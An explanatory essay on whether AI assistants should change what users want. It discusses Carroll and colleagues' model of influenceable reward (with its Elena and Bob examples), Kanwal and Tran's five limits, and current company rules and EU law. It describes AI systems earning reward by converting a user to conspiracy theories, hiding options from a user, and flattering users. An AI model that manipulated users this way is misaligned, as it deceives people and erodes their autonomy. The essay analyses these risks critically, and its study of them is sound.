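A single conversation can shift an opinion, but most of the shift wears off. It can also change behaviour, and *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizeable effects on political actions. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) points out that most of this research has covered public policy and people in Britain and the United States. None of these experiments tested whether talking to an assistant every day for years changes what people want from life.

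### When the influence changes the values that judge it

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built a mathematical model of the problem that Elena's approval raises. In the standard model of an AI system that learns by reward, the system acts, the situation changes, and a fixed formula scores the result. In their model, the action can also change the person. They use θ for the person's state of mind, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions, and give each θ its own scoring formula. Two versions of Elena can then score the same evening differently, and the assistant's actions affect which version does the scoring.

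Suppose an evening is worth 6 to her by her present values if the assistant leaves her alone. If it influences her, an evening will be worth 4 by her present values and 9 by her new ones.

| | Scored by her present values | Scored by the values she has at the time |
|---|---|---|
| **Left alone** | 6 | 6 |
| **Influenced** | 4 | 9 |
| **Effect of the influence** | −2 | +3 |

Scoring every evening by her present values, which Carroll and colleagues call "initial reward", gives a loss of 2 points an evening, so the assistant should leave her alone. If each evening is instead scored by the values she has that evening ("real-time reward"), the result is a gain of 3 points, so the assistant should go ahead.

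Elena's present values are a reasonable place to start, because they are the only ones she has. But treating them as final would prevent almost any education. At 15, she may have thought chess was a waste of time, and few people would let a 15-year-old decide how she should spend her evenings at 40.

Real-time reward has the opposite fault: it rewards a system for changing anyone who is hard to please. The assistant could score still higher by teaching Elena to love something easy to supply, such as soap operas. The gain of 3 is also the difference between marks given by two versions of Elena. The new Elena may be happier, or she may just mark more generously. Asking her to mark the old chess evenings too would put both marks on one scale, but the assistant would still have changed the person giving them.

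Carroll and colleagues illustrate the danger with Bob, whom an AI system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. Bob hates the first conspiracy theory the system shows him, which gives it a reward of −100. He likes the ones after that, and each gives a reward of +100. The total is above zero by the third, so a system that maximises real-time reward will convert him.

Initial reward can also lead a system to change people. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. A system that serves this ambition will push him into writing poetry, and he will then hate his life.

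Developers already face this problem because they often train chatbots on people's ratings of finished answers, which Carroll and colleagues compare to scoring everything by the person's final state of mind. A system can earn a good rating by helping someone or by winning them over, and this may partly explain why chatbots flatter people.

The paper compares eight scoring standards and finds that each either rewards some undesirable influence or makes the system too cautious to be useful. The most careful standard lets a system act only if every version of the person it could produce would rate the result at least as highly as doing nothing. Elena's present self would object to the choir, so the assistant would have to let her keep playing chess. But the same standard might stop a therapy chatbot from helping a depressed man who saw no point in recovering.

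### Kanwal and Tran's five limits

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, start from the assumption that AI systems will shape what people want, and propose rules for how they may do it. A system could try to improve someone's life, but only within five limits:

- It should not create lasting conflict between her immediate wants and her deeper goals and values.
- She should be able to endorse what happened when she looks back on it.
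- It may change her preferences only so far and so fast, compared with how they would otherwise have developed.
- It should not make her beliefs about relevant facts less accurate.
- The less certain it is about what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

The limit on looking back is weak because Father Simon endorsed his own thought reform, so his captors could have claimed to meet it. The limit on size and speed is more useful because it doesn't depend on the changed person's approval, and his captors would almost certainly have failed it. A slow change also gives Elena time to notice and object, and her sister time to ask what happened to the chess.

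But someone has to decide how much an assistant may change Elena in a year, and compared with what. Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing its influence with minimal intervention in some cases and with a human tutor in others, such as education. They also think a system may need to intervene more when people's existing preferences reflect addiction, discrimination or violence. Few people would object to that in the case of addiction. But Pauline Collier's doctors, who thought her attraction to women was a disorder, would also have claimed this exception, as would deprogrammers, who thought a convert's faith was a form of captivity.

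Kanwal and Tran accept that somebody must still choose which changes count as improvements, and they want designers to state these choices openly. This would help because critics can challenge a written limit more easily than a hidden one, but it doesn't tell designers which limits to set. Elena could make some of the choices herself. If she tells the assistant that she wants to get out more, it can help her with a goal of her own, but her choices wouldn't cover changes she never thought to ask for.

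### One adviser for very many people

Parents, priests and advertisers have always shaped what people want without agreeing on how to do it well. But a friend who wrongly thinks everyone should join a choir can misjudge only a few people. If one model advises 100 million people and changes what 1% of them want, it has influenced a million people. Gârbacea (2026) points out in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that developers train models on the preferences of a few thousand people and then deploy them to billions. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that companies that control the most persuasive systems could also gain power by deciding which positions those systems will argue for.

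An assistant may also have far more information about Elena than a missionary has about the person who opens the door. So far, personal information has helped AI persuaders less than many people feared. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, it added only 0.43 points on average, though other researchers have found larger effects. But the models in those 2025 experiments had at most a person's opinion, the reasons for it and nine facts such as age and party, while an assistant that had read Elena's messages for five years would have much more to draw on, including when she was lonely.

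Elena may also not notice the influence. Participants in the political experiments knew what they were discussing, and Georgia Kyriakaki soon realised that the couple in her home wanted to talk about religion. But Elena's assistant can influence her while answering questions about train times and dinner, and she is unlikely to argue with a suggestion that she takes for a search result.

The greatest danger may be an error that many people share. Most American psychiatrists were wrong about homosexuality for decades, but some doctors disagreed, and many gay people never saw a psychiatrist. If most people relied on a few models that promoted the same mistaken idea of a good life, fewer people would live differently and could show what was wrong with it. Most of the people the models had changed would approve of the change, and the developers might take this as proof of success. But once somebody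 found the mistake, a company could correct a model for everyone at once. Researchers can also test a model before its release, which nobody could do with a deprogrammer such as Ted Patrick.

### Can an assistant avoid influencing people?

Defenders of benevolent influence reply that an assistant can't avoid influencing people. Kanwal and Tran call preventing such influence "an implausible goal". If Elena asks what she could do tonight, the assistant has to list something first, and listing chess first influences her too. If it refuses to answer, she may follow an advertisement from a company that doesn't care whether she is happy.

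They are right that no answer is perfectly neutral, but that doesn't excuse trying to change what people want, just as unavoidable bumps on the packed underground train don't excuse a deliberate shove. The assistant might mention the choir because Elena asked what was on nearby, or because its developers reward it for making solitary people sociable. She would read the same sentence either way, but only in the second case would the assistant have a reason to hide a chess tournament she would have liked to know about.

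Developers can't stop their systems from affecting people, but they can try not to reward the systems for changing people. Even this is difficult, because a system can acquire an incentive to influence people when its designers meant only to satisfy them, as Carroll and colleagues show. Making the system plan less far ahead removes some of these incentives but leaves others, such as the incentive to offer clickbait.

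### What the current rules cover

Anthropic trains its Claude models on a constitution that describes how they should behave, and published a new version in January 2026. Anthropic expects Claude to influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound arguments, and accurate and relevant appeals to emotion, and not to exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. If Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, or expects the person to be upset on finding out, it should treat this as a warning sign. Anthropic also wants Claude to be wary of promoting its own views, partly because it talks to so many people.

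These rules also apply to benevolent influence, because they restrict the means regardless of the aim. If Elena would be annoyed to learn why the chess tournaments had disappeared, her assistant would have failed Anthropic's test. But open encouragement would pass, and Anthropic also wants Claude to care about users' long-term wellbeing, so Claude has to judge how much encouragement is too much. One of Anthropic's tests for whether someone relies on Claude too heavily is whether, on reflection, they would endorse their reliance. If years of talking to Claude have changed how they reflect, this test has the same problem as trusting Elena's approval.

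OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, forbids an assistant from steering users in pursuit of its own agenda, including by concealing relevant facts or leaving out viewpoints. This rule covers some benevolent influence too, though less clearly. Elena asked for recommendations and the assistant changed how she lived, so its plan to make her sociable looks like an agenda, even if a kind one. But if another company had built the assistant on OpenAI's model and given it that goal, the agenda would not quite be the assistant's own.

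Both documents are company policies. The companies can change them, and may not fully succeed in training their models to follow them. Article 5 of the EU AI Act is law and has applied since February 2025. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It also bans systems that distort people's behaviour by exploiting their age, disability, or social or economic situation. A company that breaks either rule can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

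Good intentions are no defence under Article 5, because it covers techniques that have a distorting effect as well as those meant to have one. But both bans apply only if the system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The bans might cover a chatbot that deceived a lonely man into cutting off his family because its designers thought he would be better off without them. They almost certainly would not cover Elena's assistant. She loses something every evening by her old values, but only she could complain, and she no longer wants to.
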